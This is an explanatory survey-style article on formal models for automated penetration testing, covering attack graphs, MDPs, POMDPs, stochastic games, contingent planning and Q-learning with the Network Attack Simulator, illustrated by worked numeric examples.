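# Reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing: formal models of attack and defence as a game

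## Penetration testing as a problem of sequential decisions

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The tester scans the network for machines and services, takes control of one machine with an exploit (a program or piece of data that turns a flaw into access), and moves from there towards whatever the owner most wants to protect. The tester then reports the route so that the owner can close it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked on automating parts of this job by describing it mathematically as a series of choices under uncertainty and, in some versions, as a game between an attacker and a defender. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward, reached the field about twenty years later.

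The order of steps in a penetration test matters because what a tester can do next depends on the access and information gained so far. Most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would, according to the *penetration testing* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards institute, which draws on Souppaya and Scarfone (2008). *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides the usual workflow into reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploitation, privilege escalation (gaining higher access rights) and documentation. The owner gives the tester full information at the start of a white-box test, some in a grey-box test and none in a black-box test.

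Outside firms or an organisation's own security staff carry out penetration tests. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre runs the CHECK scheme, which has standards for tests of government bodies and critical infrastructure (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*). Under the UK housing ministry's internal guidance, MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, teams should have their services tested at least every 12 months by either a CHECK firm or the ministry's own security staff.

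Few organisations test that often. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 13% of businesses and 7% of charities reported a penetration test in the previous 12 months. More than half of the firms in the sample were micro businesses, many of them presumably with little to test, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to large companies. The main obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. Schwartz (2019), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2015 estimate by the networking company Cisco of more than a million unfilled security jobs worldwide. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) also points out that a test can never prove a system secure, because nobody can list every possible vulnerability, and that its result holds only for the moment of the test. A program that could repeat the test every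 week might be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than a good human tester.

### Finding an attack and carrying one out

"Automated penetration testing" covers both planning an attack in a model of a network and carrying one out on the network itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing*, separate decision-making (choosing the target, path and method) from execution, in which tools perform the chosen actions. Most of the literature is about decision-making. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) argues that attack planning is just one part of the process, and that researchers have yet to demonstrate reinforcement learning widely on real systems.

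Attack plans can be useful even if they are never executed. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes a commercial product whose main value lay in finding relevant attacks for human security officers to look at. The product scans the network broadly, then passes the most plausible configuration to a planner. An attack path the planner finds is a hypothesis about the real network, and it may be wrong if the scan was wrong. Finding no path proves even less, and Hoffmann warns against concluding "proved safety" from it, since no model of a modern network is complete.

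### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how individual attack steps chain together. Each step has preconditions and effects. For example, a step might require that the tester controls a machine that can reach the target and that the target runs a certain service. Its effect is that the tester now controls the target. Swiler and Phillips (1998) introduced the idea at Sandia National Laboratories in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Their proposed system builds the graph from a library of generic attack steps, a file on the network's layout and settings, and a profile of the attacker's skill and equipment. The graph's nodes are stages of an attack, and its edges are single actions, each with a cost or a probability of success.

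A hypothetical network of three machines shows why this is useful. A web server faces the internet, and behind it are an office computer and a database server that holds customer records. The tester can reach only the web server at first, but can reach the other two machines after taking control of it. Each exploit attempt takes 4 points of effort. Exploits succeed 80% of the time, except that an attack on the database server directly from the web server succeeds only 25% of the time.

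An exploit that works four times in five needs 1.25 attempts on average, or 5 points. One that works one time in four needs four attempts, or 16 points. The direct route to the customer records totals 5 + 16 = 21 points, and the detour through the office computer totals 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Swiler and Phillips find such routes with shortest-path algorithms, and because the weights are estimates, they consider all the near-shortest paths together. The owner can also use the graph to test the effect of changes. Patching the office computer, which holds nothing of value itself, would raise the lowest total for reaching the records from 15 points to 21, an effect that a scanner checking machines one at a time could not show.

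Later researchers made attack graphs practical for larger networks. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) credits Sheyner and co-authors with constructing the graphs automatically through model checking, a systematic search of the states a system can reach. It credits Ammann and co-authors with a way to prune the graph that relies on monotonicity, the assumption that attackers never lose what they have gained. It also notes that researchers in this tradition compute their rules once, from a snapshot of the network.

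### Three sources of uncertainty

A snapshot leaves out much of what makes penetration testing hard. In *POMDP + Information-Decay*, Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020) name three sources of uncertainty: the tester does not know the network, unreliable attack tools can make actions fail, and a defender may make changes during the test. The formal models differ mainly in which of these they include.

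If actions can fail but the tester has a perfect map of the network, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent acts in steps. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next; in the example, it is the list of machines the tester controls. An *action* is a scan or an exploit aimed at a particular machine. The *transition function* $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An exploit against the database server from the office computer succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.2. A *reward* is a number that follows each action, here −4 for every attempt and +100 for capturing the database server, which ends the attack. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so how the tester got into the office computer does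 not matter.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most authors also reduce later rewards by a discount factor, but the example does not. Going through the office computer yields an average of 100 − 15 = 85 points, compared with 79 for attacking the database server directly.

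### Planning and learning

Anyone who knows the transition function and the rewards can compute the best policy without touching the network. This is planning. The calculation uses the value $V(s)$, the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under the best policy, and $Q(s,a)$, the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the best policy afterwards. With $R(s,a)$ for the expected immediate reward,

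$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Once the tester controls the web server, an exploit against the office computer has a $Q$ of 90, and one against the database server has a $Q$ of 88.5. The gap is small because a tester whose direct attack fails can still take the detour.

Reinforcement learning starts without $T$. The agent acts, sees the reward and the new state, and adjusts its estimates. In Q-learning, one common method, each experience shifts one estimate a little:

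$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the agent has just received and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. Littman explains in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that no transition function appears because the outcomes already occur with the probabilities that $T$ would have given. The estimates converge on the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lets $\alpha$ shrink slowly enough. In the example, a direct attack on the database server scores 96 when it works and 86 when it fails, so even an agent that already knew the value of every later state would need dozens of attempts to notice that the average is 1.5 points below the alternative. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*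 (2020) covers at length a middle way, in which the agent uses its experience to estimate $T$ and the rewards and then plans with the estimates.

Schwartz argues for reinforcement learning on the grounds that software and exploits change too fast for anyone to keep an accurate model of their outcomes up to date, and reinforcement learning does not need one. This is less of an advantage when the agent trains in a simulator, as agents nearly always do, because real networks are slow and expensive to train on and someone would have to reset them after each attack. In Schwartz's own simulator, the experimenter enters a success probability for every exploit beforehand. The agent never sees these probabilities, but a planner could have used them. Schwartz also makes a better argument, which is that reinforcement learning can help when a model exists but is too large to solve.

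### A network the tester cannot see

If the agent has no map of the network, the problem can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from observations, such as the result of a scan or the failure of an exploit. It keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

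Suppose the office computer runs one of two services, each with its own exploit, and the tester thinks the first service 60% likely. The right exploit works four times in five, as before, and the wrong one never works. The tester tries the first exploit and it fails. Either the service was the wrong one or the tester had bad luck, and by Bayes' rule the probability of the first service drops to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.23.$$

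If a scan that costs 1 point reveals the service, the tester should scan first. Scanning and then using the right exploit costs 6 points on average, against 7.6 for alternating blindly between the two exploits. A tester who began 95% sure should attack at once and scan only after a failure, which costs about 5.4 points on average. An MDP cannot represent this reasoning, because an agent that sees the whole state has nothing to learn from a scan. Real scans are also less informative than this one. Hoffmann gives the example of a scan that only narrows a machine's operating system down to a few candidates.

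### A defender who responds

An MDP or a POMDP can treat a defender who patches machines at random moments, whatever the tester does, as a chance event, but not a defender who reacts to the tester. As Littman points out, other agents in an MDP can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

The model for several adaptive agents is the *stochastic game*, or Markov game, which Shapley introduced. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* describes it as a game in which all players choose their actions simultaneously and independently in each round, and the current state and all their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each player has a separate reward. In the three-machine network, the tester might attack the office computer in the same round that the defender patches it.

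A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Both players can then share one reward function, which the tester tries to maximize and the defender tries to minimize. A *general-sum* game doesn't require gains and losses to match. The example is general-sum if we take its numbers literally. The 100 points for the customer records may be the defender's loss, but nobody gains the 4 points of effort the tester spends on each exploit, and if the defender takes the database server offline for an afternoon, the tester doesn't gain from the lost business. In either kind of game, the tester's best policy depends on the defender's policy, and in a zero-sum game the safest policy may be to choose actions at random.

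A model that includes all three sources of uncertainty is a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which the players see only part of the state. Schwartz and colleagues say that penetration testing is essentially such a game. They add that these games are even harder to solve than POMDPs, and that most authors therefore leave something out of their models.

| Model | Unknown network | Actions that fail | Defender |
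|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph with a planner | no | usually only as a higher cost | no |
| MDP | only as a lower chance of success | yes | only as fixed chance events |
| POMDP | yes | yes | only as fixed chance events |
| Stochastic game | no | yes | yes |
| Partially observable stochastic game | yes | yes | yes |

Hoffmann left the defender out of the model "in order to focus on simpler things first", and doubted whether a single intrusion is naturally a game at all, since the game is basically over once the defender notices the intrusion. That seems right for an attack that ends when it is discovered. A game model is worth the extra difficulty when the defender responds and the intrusion continues anyway, for instance because the defender has closed one route without finding the attacker on another.

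### From attack graphs to language models

Researchers took up these models roughly in order of difficulty, but went back to the simpler MDP after proposing the POMDP. After the attack graphs of 1998, Boddy and co-authors applied classical planning to the problem in 2005, assuming full knowledge of the network and actions that always work. The company Core Security put a planner into a commercial product in 2010, and Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann proposed a POMDP in 2011. Schwartz's thesis, finished in late 2018, was the first application of reinforcement learning to penetration testing that its author knew of, and it used an MDP. Many others did the same. Simon and colleagues found in 2025 that most work with simulated training still let the agent see the full state, an assumption the POMDP researchers had criticised long before. Researchers have since developed language-model agents, which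 Wang and colleagues list beside attack graphs and reinforcement learning as a way of making the tester's decisions.

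## The lone tester and the unknown network

The simplest formal models of penetration testing have no defender. Nobody monitors, repairs or changes the network during the attack, so the difficulty depends on how much the tester knows about it. The company Core Security started with a model in which the tester knows everything. In most later work on the lone tester, researchers try to drop that assumption without making the problem too large to solve.

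### Planning with a complete map

Core Security sells a penetration testing framework, a program that stores a large collection of exploits and lets the user launch them. By 2010 it held about 700, and choosing among them had become a job in itself. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, connected the framework to a planner, a general-purpose program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. (Sarraute co-wrote this paper and three others discussed below. All four came out between 2010 and 2012 and went online in 2013.)

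The researchers described each exploit as an action in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Each action has preconditions and an effect, like a step in an attack graph. It also adds the exploit's average running time to a total that the planner is designed to keep low. An exploit needs a separate action for every operating system it works on, so almost 300 exploits became about 1,800 actions.

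A complete attack graph grows exponentially with the number of machines, and a 2005 survey found that most algorithms for building one could handle only networks of fewer than 20 machines. A planner avoids this problem by exploring only part of the graph. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues could plan an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. The framework could then carry out the plan, but the plan reached its goal only if every exploit in it worked. The researchers assumed that all scanning was already done and left incomplete knowledge of the network for future work.

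Hoffmann, who advised the company, later listed this model's assumptions. The tester knows which machines can reach which others and what software each one runs. The attack changes neither the connections nor the software, and the tester never loses what it has gained. Every action is a hop, which requires control of one machine and gives control of another.

These assumptions make the problem much easier than it looks. The tester knows the configurations and they never change, so it can discard in advance every exploit that would fail. Each remaining exploit is a link from one machine to another, with a weight. For a single target, the attack with the lowest total weight is then the shortest path through the graph of machines, which a textbook method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find without a planner. In the three-machine example of the previous section, that path is the 15-point route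 through the office computer. Core Security's weights, like those in the example, combine an exploit's running time with how often it tends to work.

With several targets, the attacks can share steps. Reaching both the office computer and the database server takes 15 points in total rather than 10 + 15 = 25, because the route to the database server already passes through the office computer. For an unlimited number of targets, this becomes the Steiner tree problem, the search for the set of links with the lowest total that joins a given set of nodes, which is much harder than finding a shortest path. But a single target is realistic, and Hoffmann admits that it may seem surprising that Core Security used a planner. An off-the-shelf planner saved development time, and it let the company add more complicated actions later and have the tool list several attacks for a human to consider.

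Lucangeli Obes and colleagues say that their approach does not need the assumption that nothing is ever lost, while Hoffmann counts that assumption as part of the model. Both seem to be right, because PDDL can describe an exploit that crashes its target, but the exploits in the published model only add to the machines the attacker controls.

Researchers still use this kind of model. *SPEAR* (2025) describes a security tool whose planner chooses the starting point and target that give the lowest-cost attack. According to *CVE2AP* (2026), most existing approaches still rely on people to write the PDDL descriptions, which takes expertise in both security and planning.

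### Fixed chances of success

Core Security's tool has to scan the network before planning because users install and update programs themselves. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) object that the scans take time and create network traffic, and that the planner then ignores any uncertainty that remains.

One way to represent the uncertainty is to give each exploit a fixed probability of success. In *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013) took these probabilities from Core Security's own tests of its exploits. If several exploits could take over the same machine and each works or fails independently, the tester should try them in increasing order of $t/p$, where $t$ is the time an exploit takes and $p$ is its probability of success.

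For example, suppose one exploit takes 10 minutes and works half the time, and another takes 4 minutes and works a quarter of the time. Dividing time by probability of success gives 20 for the first and 16 for the second, so the tester should start with the second, even though it is less reliable. The attempts then take 11.5 minutes on average (4 + 0.75 × 10), compared with 12 minutes (10 + 0.5 × 4) in the other order. The rule takes very little computation, and the researchers could use it to plan attacks on networks of up to 1,000 machines.

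Exploits often fail for a shared reason, such as a protection mechanism on the target that blocks all of them, so one failure is evidence that the others will fail too. The method ignores this because it assumes that exploit outcomes are independent. It also needs the scans to determine which probabilities apply to which machine.

### Hiding the configuration instead

In the POMDP that Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann proposed, all the uncertainty is instead in the tester's belief about the state. Every action has a deterministic outcome. Whether an exploit works depends only on what the target runs, which the tester doesn't fully know.

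The tester still knows which machines are connected and what the firewalls between them block, because these change rarely. The hidden part of the state is the configuration of each machine that the tester does not yet control. Scans do not change the state, but they narrow the tester's belief about it. A scan always gives the same result for the same configuration, but several configurations can give the same result. An exploit changes the state if it works and provides information even if it fails, and a few exploits can crash the target.

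The reward for an action $a$ that takes the network from state $s$ to state $s'$ has three parts:

$$r(s,a,s') = r_e(s,a,s') + r_t(a) + r_d(a)$$

Here $r_e$ is the value of the target machine if an exploit has just succeeded and zero otherwise, $r_t$ is a negative number for the time the action takes, and $r_d$ is a negative number for the risk of detection. Detection itself never happens in the model, so the risk only lowers the tester's reward.

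The tester can also give up at any time for a reward of zero, so it never has to keep losing points when only bad exploits are left. It should continue only while some further course of action has a positive expected value. Repeating an action never helps, because the outcome would be the same. A sensible attack therefore always ends, and the model doesn't need to discount later rewards.

The tester also needs an initial belief. Sarraute and colleagues assume that the previous penetration test gave perfect knowledge of every machine, and that programs have been updated at random since then. If a program has a 2% chance of being patched each day (an invented figure), the probability that it is still unpatched after 30 days is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. Their full calculation tracks many program versions and rules out combinations that cannot run together.

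*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reports that the POMDP took longest to solve when the gap between tests was intermediate. Soon after a test little has changed, and long afterwards most programs have reached their latest version, so the tester can guess well at either time. *NASimJax* (2026) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning. Each training episode starts by drawing a hidden context that governs how the network behaves for the rest of the episode.

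### When one failure is enough

The main example in the 2012 paper has one target machine and two exploits, here called A and B. Each attacks a different program, and both fail if a certain protection mechanism is on. Taking the machine adds 100 points, every scan or exploit subtracts 10, and there is no risk of detection.

Even this small problem has 20 states. The protection is on or off, and each of the two programs is absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 configurations. In one of the other two states the tester controls the machine, and in the other the tester has given up.

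If a scan shows that A's program is probably there, B has about a 20% chance of working. Trying B is then worth 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points on average, so the tester should try it. But if the tester has already tried A and it failed, the protection is probably on, and B's chance drops to about 5%. Trying B is now worth 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 points, so the tester should give up on this machine or look for an attack that the protection does not block.

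The paper does not print the full belief behind these figures, but the following invented one reproduces them.

| | B would work | B would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A would work | 16% | 4% |
| A would fail | 4% | 76% |

B works in 16 + 4 = 20% of cases overall. A's failure rules out the top row, leaving 80% of cases, and B works in only 4/80 = 5% of those. A tester who tries A and then stops earns 10 points on average. A planner that treated the exploits as independent would try B after A failed, and would calculate an expected total of 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 points. The tester would actually average 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 points.

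The tester uses the same reasoning to decide when to scan. In another example by Sarraute and colleagues, the tester has four exploits, two of which use the same port (a numbered entry point for network traffic). The best policy is to scan that port first. If it is open, the tester immediately launches the exploit for the most common operating system, because identifying the target's system first would not be worthwhile. Under the classical approach, the tester would have scanned everything beforehand.

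This way of choosing between scans and exploits has carried over to language-model agents. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that keeps a probability for each part of the network and continues observing while that has a higher expected payoff than an exploit. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that language models handle hidden information badly because they work from a growing log of text and may jump to a conclusion after one informative observation. They had a separate program compute the exact belief and showed the model only that belief instead of the log. On a small attack-graph task and a standard POMDP puzzle, the resulting agent earned more reward than the comparison agents, including one that tracked its beliefs in ordinary language. However, the exact calculation requires a complete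 probability model of the network, which a tester on an unfamiliar network doesn't have.

### From one machine to a network

POMDPs are hard to solve for more than a few machines. If each machine can have any of $|C|$ configurations and there are $|M|$ machines, the number of states grows as

$$|S| = O\bigl(|C|^{|M|}\bigr).$$

In the example with exploits A and B, a single machine has 19 possible conditions, not counting the state in which the tester has given up. Two such machines have 361 joint conditions, five have about 2.5 million and ten have about 6 trillion. The solver must handle beliefs over all of these. In the 2011 experiments it ran out of memory at eight machines, even though each machine had only three possible conditions. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer of the time with 3 GB of memory, but a larger one would have handled only a few more machines.

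Sarraute and colleagues therefore solve POMDPs only for single machines and combine the results. Their algorithm relies on the fact that real networks consist of subnetworks, groups of machines that can all reach each other directly, with firewalls between the groups. It works on four levels:

1. **The whole network.** The algorithm splits the network at its bottlenecks, the subnetworks that every attack on the area behind them must cross. It adds the value of that area to the reward for entering the bottleneck.
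2. **Areas with several routes.** It compares the routes to each valuable subnetwork, keeps the best one and adds up the values, counting each reward only once.
3. **Subnetworks.** It chooses which machine to attack first through the firewall. From that machine, the tester can attack the neighbours with no firewall in the way.
4. **Single machines.** It builds a POMDP for each machine and passes it to a standard solver.

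The split at the first level preserves the best attack, but the second and third levels can miss it. For instance, the algorithm commits to one machine as the way into a subnetwork, whereas a more flexible tester might try a promising exploit on all the machines before trying anything else on any of them. If the solver does not overestimate the value of attacking single machines, the algorithm will not overestimate the value of attacking the network.

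The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated network modelled on one that Core Security used for its own testing, and assumed that 50 days had passed since the last penetration test. The algorithm's attacks were on average 1.96% worse than those found by solving a single POMDP for the whole network, and 14.1% worse in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the algorithm always finished in under 37 seconds.

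The two results come from networks of very different sizes. A single POMDP for the whole network could be solved only for small networks, so the quality comparison stops at six machines, and how much quality the attacks on 100 machines lost is unknown. The average loss rose with the number of machines, from −1.14% at one machine to 4.37% at six. The negative figure is presumably noise, as the researchers estimated quality from 2,000 simulated attacks. They also left open the question that would have mattered most to Core Security, whether the new method finds better attacks for the resources it uses than scanning everything and running the classical planner.

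### Two ways to simplify

Many models fall between the shortest path and the full POMDP, and in 2015 Hoffmann sorted them along two dimensions. The first is whether the tester is uncertain about nothing, about the outcomes of actions, or about the state. The second is how freely the steps of an attack can interact. In the most restricted models, each action is a hop from one machine to another. Less restricted models let an action require several things at once, such as a password and a connection, but the tester never loses anything already gained. In the most general models, an action can also do harm, for example by crashing a machine the tester needed.

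| Uncertainty | Actions are hops | Nothing is lost | Any kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest path (the Core Security model) | Classical planning without losses (many attack graphs) | Classical planning |
| In the outcomes of actions | "Canadian Hacker Problem" | MDP without losses | General MDP |
| In the state | "Canadian Hacker Problem" with hidden configurations | POMDP without losses | General POMDP (Sarraute and colleagues) |

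The "Canadian Hacker Problem" is Hoffmann's variation on the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver has a road map but does not know which roads are blocked. The tester's problem is easier in one respect, because a tester who meets a blocked link still controls all the machines gained so far and never has to go back. But the driver can see that a road is blocked on reaching it, while the tester has to attempt an exploit to find out. The POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues is in the bottom right corner because its exploits can crash their targets.

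Hoffmann was most interested in the restricted models with uncertainty, because hardly anyone had studied them and their restrictions might allow much faster algorithms. For example, the MDP without losses is very close to classical planning because each exploit either works or changes nothing.

The tester's objective is a separate choice. If the tester maximises reward, the modeller must decide how many points a database is worth, and the best attack depends on that number. Hoffmann thought it more natural to give the tester a budget and maximise the probability of reaching the target within it. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) use this criterion with an MDP in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*. They consider the MDP a good compromise between accuracy and practicality, because POMDPs are too hard both to write down and to solve.

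### Why an MDP keeps trying a failed exploit

An MDP of this sort leaves the configurations out of the state and gives each exploit a probability of success. Core Security already had statistics on how often each exploit worked against machines with a given scan result, and one could use these directly as the probabilities.

But an MDP agent cannot remember that an exploit failed. The failure leaves the state unchanged, so the exploit has the same chance of success as before, and if it was worth trying once it is worth trying again. Each attempt at exploit B loses 10 points and has a 20% chance of earning 100. In the MDP, B needs five attempts on average, so repeating it until it works is worth an average of 100 − 50 = 50 points. If the outcome instead depends on the target's configuration, B works on the first attempt on 20% of machines and never works on the other 80%. The first attempt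 is then worth 10 points on average, and each repeat after a failure loses 10.

When the tester has a budget, the same flaw inflates the probability of success. An exploit that works on 30% of machines appears to have a $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, chance of success if the budget allows ten attempts. With unlimited attempts, this apparent probability approaches 1, and the tester would appear able to reach almost any target eventually. Hoffmann compares this to throwing dice until the right number comes up.

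To prevent this, Hoffmann would allow each exploit only once per target. The state must then list the exploits still available, but the agent can no longer gain from repetition. The rule doesn't account for dependence between exploits. After A fails, B still has a 20% chance of success in the MDP, so the tester still makes the attempt that loses 5 points on average. Hoffmann suggests recording which property of the target a failed exploit relied on and excluding other exploits that need the same property.

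All of this assumes that a failed exploit would fail again. Hoffmann concedes that some exploits depend on what the target is running at the time, but considers this rare. Speicher and colleagues allow for exploits that are random by nature, and in the three-machine example of the previous section, each attempt succeeded or failed independently of earlier ones. A second attempt at such exploits can make sense, and a model that allows only one would understate what the tester can do. A single success rate cannot distinguish an exploit that works half the time on every machine from one that always works on half of them, but repeated attempts on the same machine could.

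### Planning without probabilities

The POMDP avoids these problems but needs an initial belief, and Hoffmann called the question of where to get one "wide open". The model of random software updates was a stopgap. *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani, Hoffmann et al., 2018) proposes doing without the probabilities. In contingent planning, a belief is just the set of configurations the tester considers possible. The office computer may run one service or the other, and the model assigns no probability to either.

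The plan is a tree in which an exploit leads to a single next step and a scan leads to two branches, one for each result. Checking whether an exploit worked counts as a scan, so the tester can change course after a failure. Standard contingent planning requires every branch to end at the goal, but some networks have no route to the target, so no such plan would exist for them. Shmaryahu and colleagues therefore let a branch end early if the tester could not reach the target in any configuration still possible. This replaces the POMDP's option of giving up and removes the need to set a penalty for it.

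An agent with this rule can't deliberately steer into a dead end so that it can stop, because exploits do not alter the configurations. The configurations determine whether a route to the target exists before the attack begins, and the tester can only discover whether there is one.

The drawback is that the tester cannot distinguish an exploit that is unlikely to work from one that is likely to. After exploit A fails, B still has a 5% chance of working, so the plan has to include B if there is no other way to the target. The POMDP tester would have stopped after A failed. The more persistent tester may be more useful to an owner who wants to know every way in, but it is a worse imitation of an attacker with limited time.

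Shmaryahu and colleagues tried their planner on models of two organisations' networks, built from scans. Earlier experiments in this line of research had used artificial networks. For the first network, with 35 machines, the planner took 116 seconds to produce a 1,435-step plan. A POMDP of that network would have about $2^{8750}$ states. The second network had 95 machines, and the paper gives 3,270 as both the time in seconds and the number of steps, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Nobody attacked the two networks themselves, and the vulnerabilities in the models are ones the scanner flagged as possible.

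An earlier workshop paper by Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, reports the same 116 seconds for what appears to be the same network. It adds that the planner followed only scan results that matched the machines' true operating systems and software, so the plan branched only on whether exploits worked. A plan that covered every possible scan result would have been larger.

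To check the quality of the plans, the researchers cut networks of two or three machines out of the data and also solved them as POMDPs. On the five networks that the POMDP solver could handle, the contingent plans earned between 7% and 20% less reward than the POMDP solutions. On the largest of the five, the solver took almost an hour, while the contingent planner took a fifth of a second. Much of the plans' quality came from the planner's rule for choosing its next action, which was to head for the target along the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. A random variant of the planner earned far less, and its average reward was negative on four of the six networks.

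The researchers set the rewards for this comparison and call them the weakest part of their modelling, so the size of the gap means little. The speed comparison is also less favourable than it looks, because the baseline is a single POMDP for the whole network. Shmaryahu and colleagues did not test the four-level method of Sarraute and colleagues, which had already planned attacks on about 100 simulated machines in under 37 seconds.

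## Learning to attack a network that does not respond

The planners in the previous section need someone to specify in advance what each exploit does, and often how likely it is to work. Schwartz's agent doesn't need such a model. It starts with a map of the network, a list of actions and a reward, and learns which actions earn rewards by attacking a simulated network thousands of times. Nobody defends the network, so the result of an action depends only on how far the attack has progressed and on chance. Other researchers soon took up the approach, including Ghanem and Chen, whose comparison with human testers is discussed later.

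### One step of Q-learning

With a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less, the Q-learning update becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's old estimate, $Q(s,a)$, and a new one based on the reward $r$ it just received and the highest return it expects from the new state $s'$. The step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of this difference that the agent corrects.

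Suppose a network has two machines, and the tester can reach machine 2 only after taking machine 1. The tester loses 1 point for every exploit attempt and gains 10 points for taking machine 2, which ends the attack. For simplicity, exploits always work on machines the tester can reach. All estimates start at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

In its first attack, the agent happens to exploit machine 1 and then machine 2. Exploiting machine 1 costs a point and leads to a state with an estimated value of zero, so the estimate for that action falls to −0.5. Exploiting machine 2 earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and nothing follows it, so its estimate rises to 4.5. When the agent exploits machine 1 again in the next attack, the update is

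$$-0.5 + 0.5\,[\,-1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 - (-0.5)\,] = 1.275.$$

The true value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, which the estimate approaches over further attacks. The agent needed a second attack before the reward for machine 2 affected its estimate for machine 1. On a longer route, the reward affects estimates one step further back with each attack.

After the first attack, the agent also rates the exploit on machine 1 (−0.5) below a pointless attempt on machine 2 from outside (still 0). It has to keep trying low-rated actions, because more experience would raise some of their ratings. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. Schwartz lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 during training. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to the ratings of actions that the agent has rarely tried in the current state.

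*Tabular* Q-learning stores a separate number for each state and action, so experience in one state has no effect on the estimates for a similar one. *Deep* Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs a value for every action. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared gap

$$\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a';\hat\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

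Here $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the network, which Schwartz refreshed every 1,000 steps. Without the copy, each adjustment to the network would also shift its training target. The agent also keeps its last 10,000 experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that it doesn't learn only from the most recent ones.

### The Network Attack Simulator

Schwartz could run only about four scans a second between two virtual machines, and an exploit took three to five seconds. The simulator in the thesis handled more than 17,000 actions a second even with 480 machines. Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati, who supervised the thesis, released the simulator in 2019 as the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), and several other groups have built on it.

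A state in NASim is a record of what the tester knows and controls. It lists whether the tester has compromised each machine, whether it can reach the machine, and whether each service on it is present, absent or unknown. The number of states grows as

$$|S| = O\bigl(3^{|E||M|}\bigr),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of exploitable services and $|M|$ the number of machines. Five services on 16 machines give about $10^{38}$ combinations. A table can still cope, because most of them never occur on a particular network and the program stores only the states it meets.

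The agent has one scan for each machine and one exploit for each service on each machine, so 16 machines and five services make 96 actions. A scan always reveals which services its target runs. An exploit can work only if the target runs the right service and the firewalls allow a path to it. The experimenter can also make success random, with a default probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Attempts are independent, so an agent can repeat a failed exploit until it works, which is the flaw Hoffmann found in earlier MDPs.

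The reward is the value of any newly compromised machine minus a penalty for the action. In the thesis, two sensitive machines were worth 10 points each and the penalty was 1 point per action. An attack, or *episode*, ended when the agent had compromised both machines or taken 500 actions.

Schwartz calls this an MDP, but the tester's knowledge doesn't determine what a scan will find. The label fits only because the agent attacks the same network in every episode, so it can memorize what each machine runs and then no longer needs to scan.

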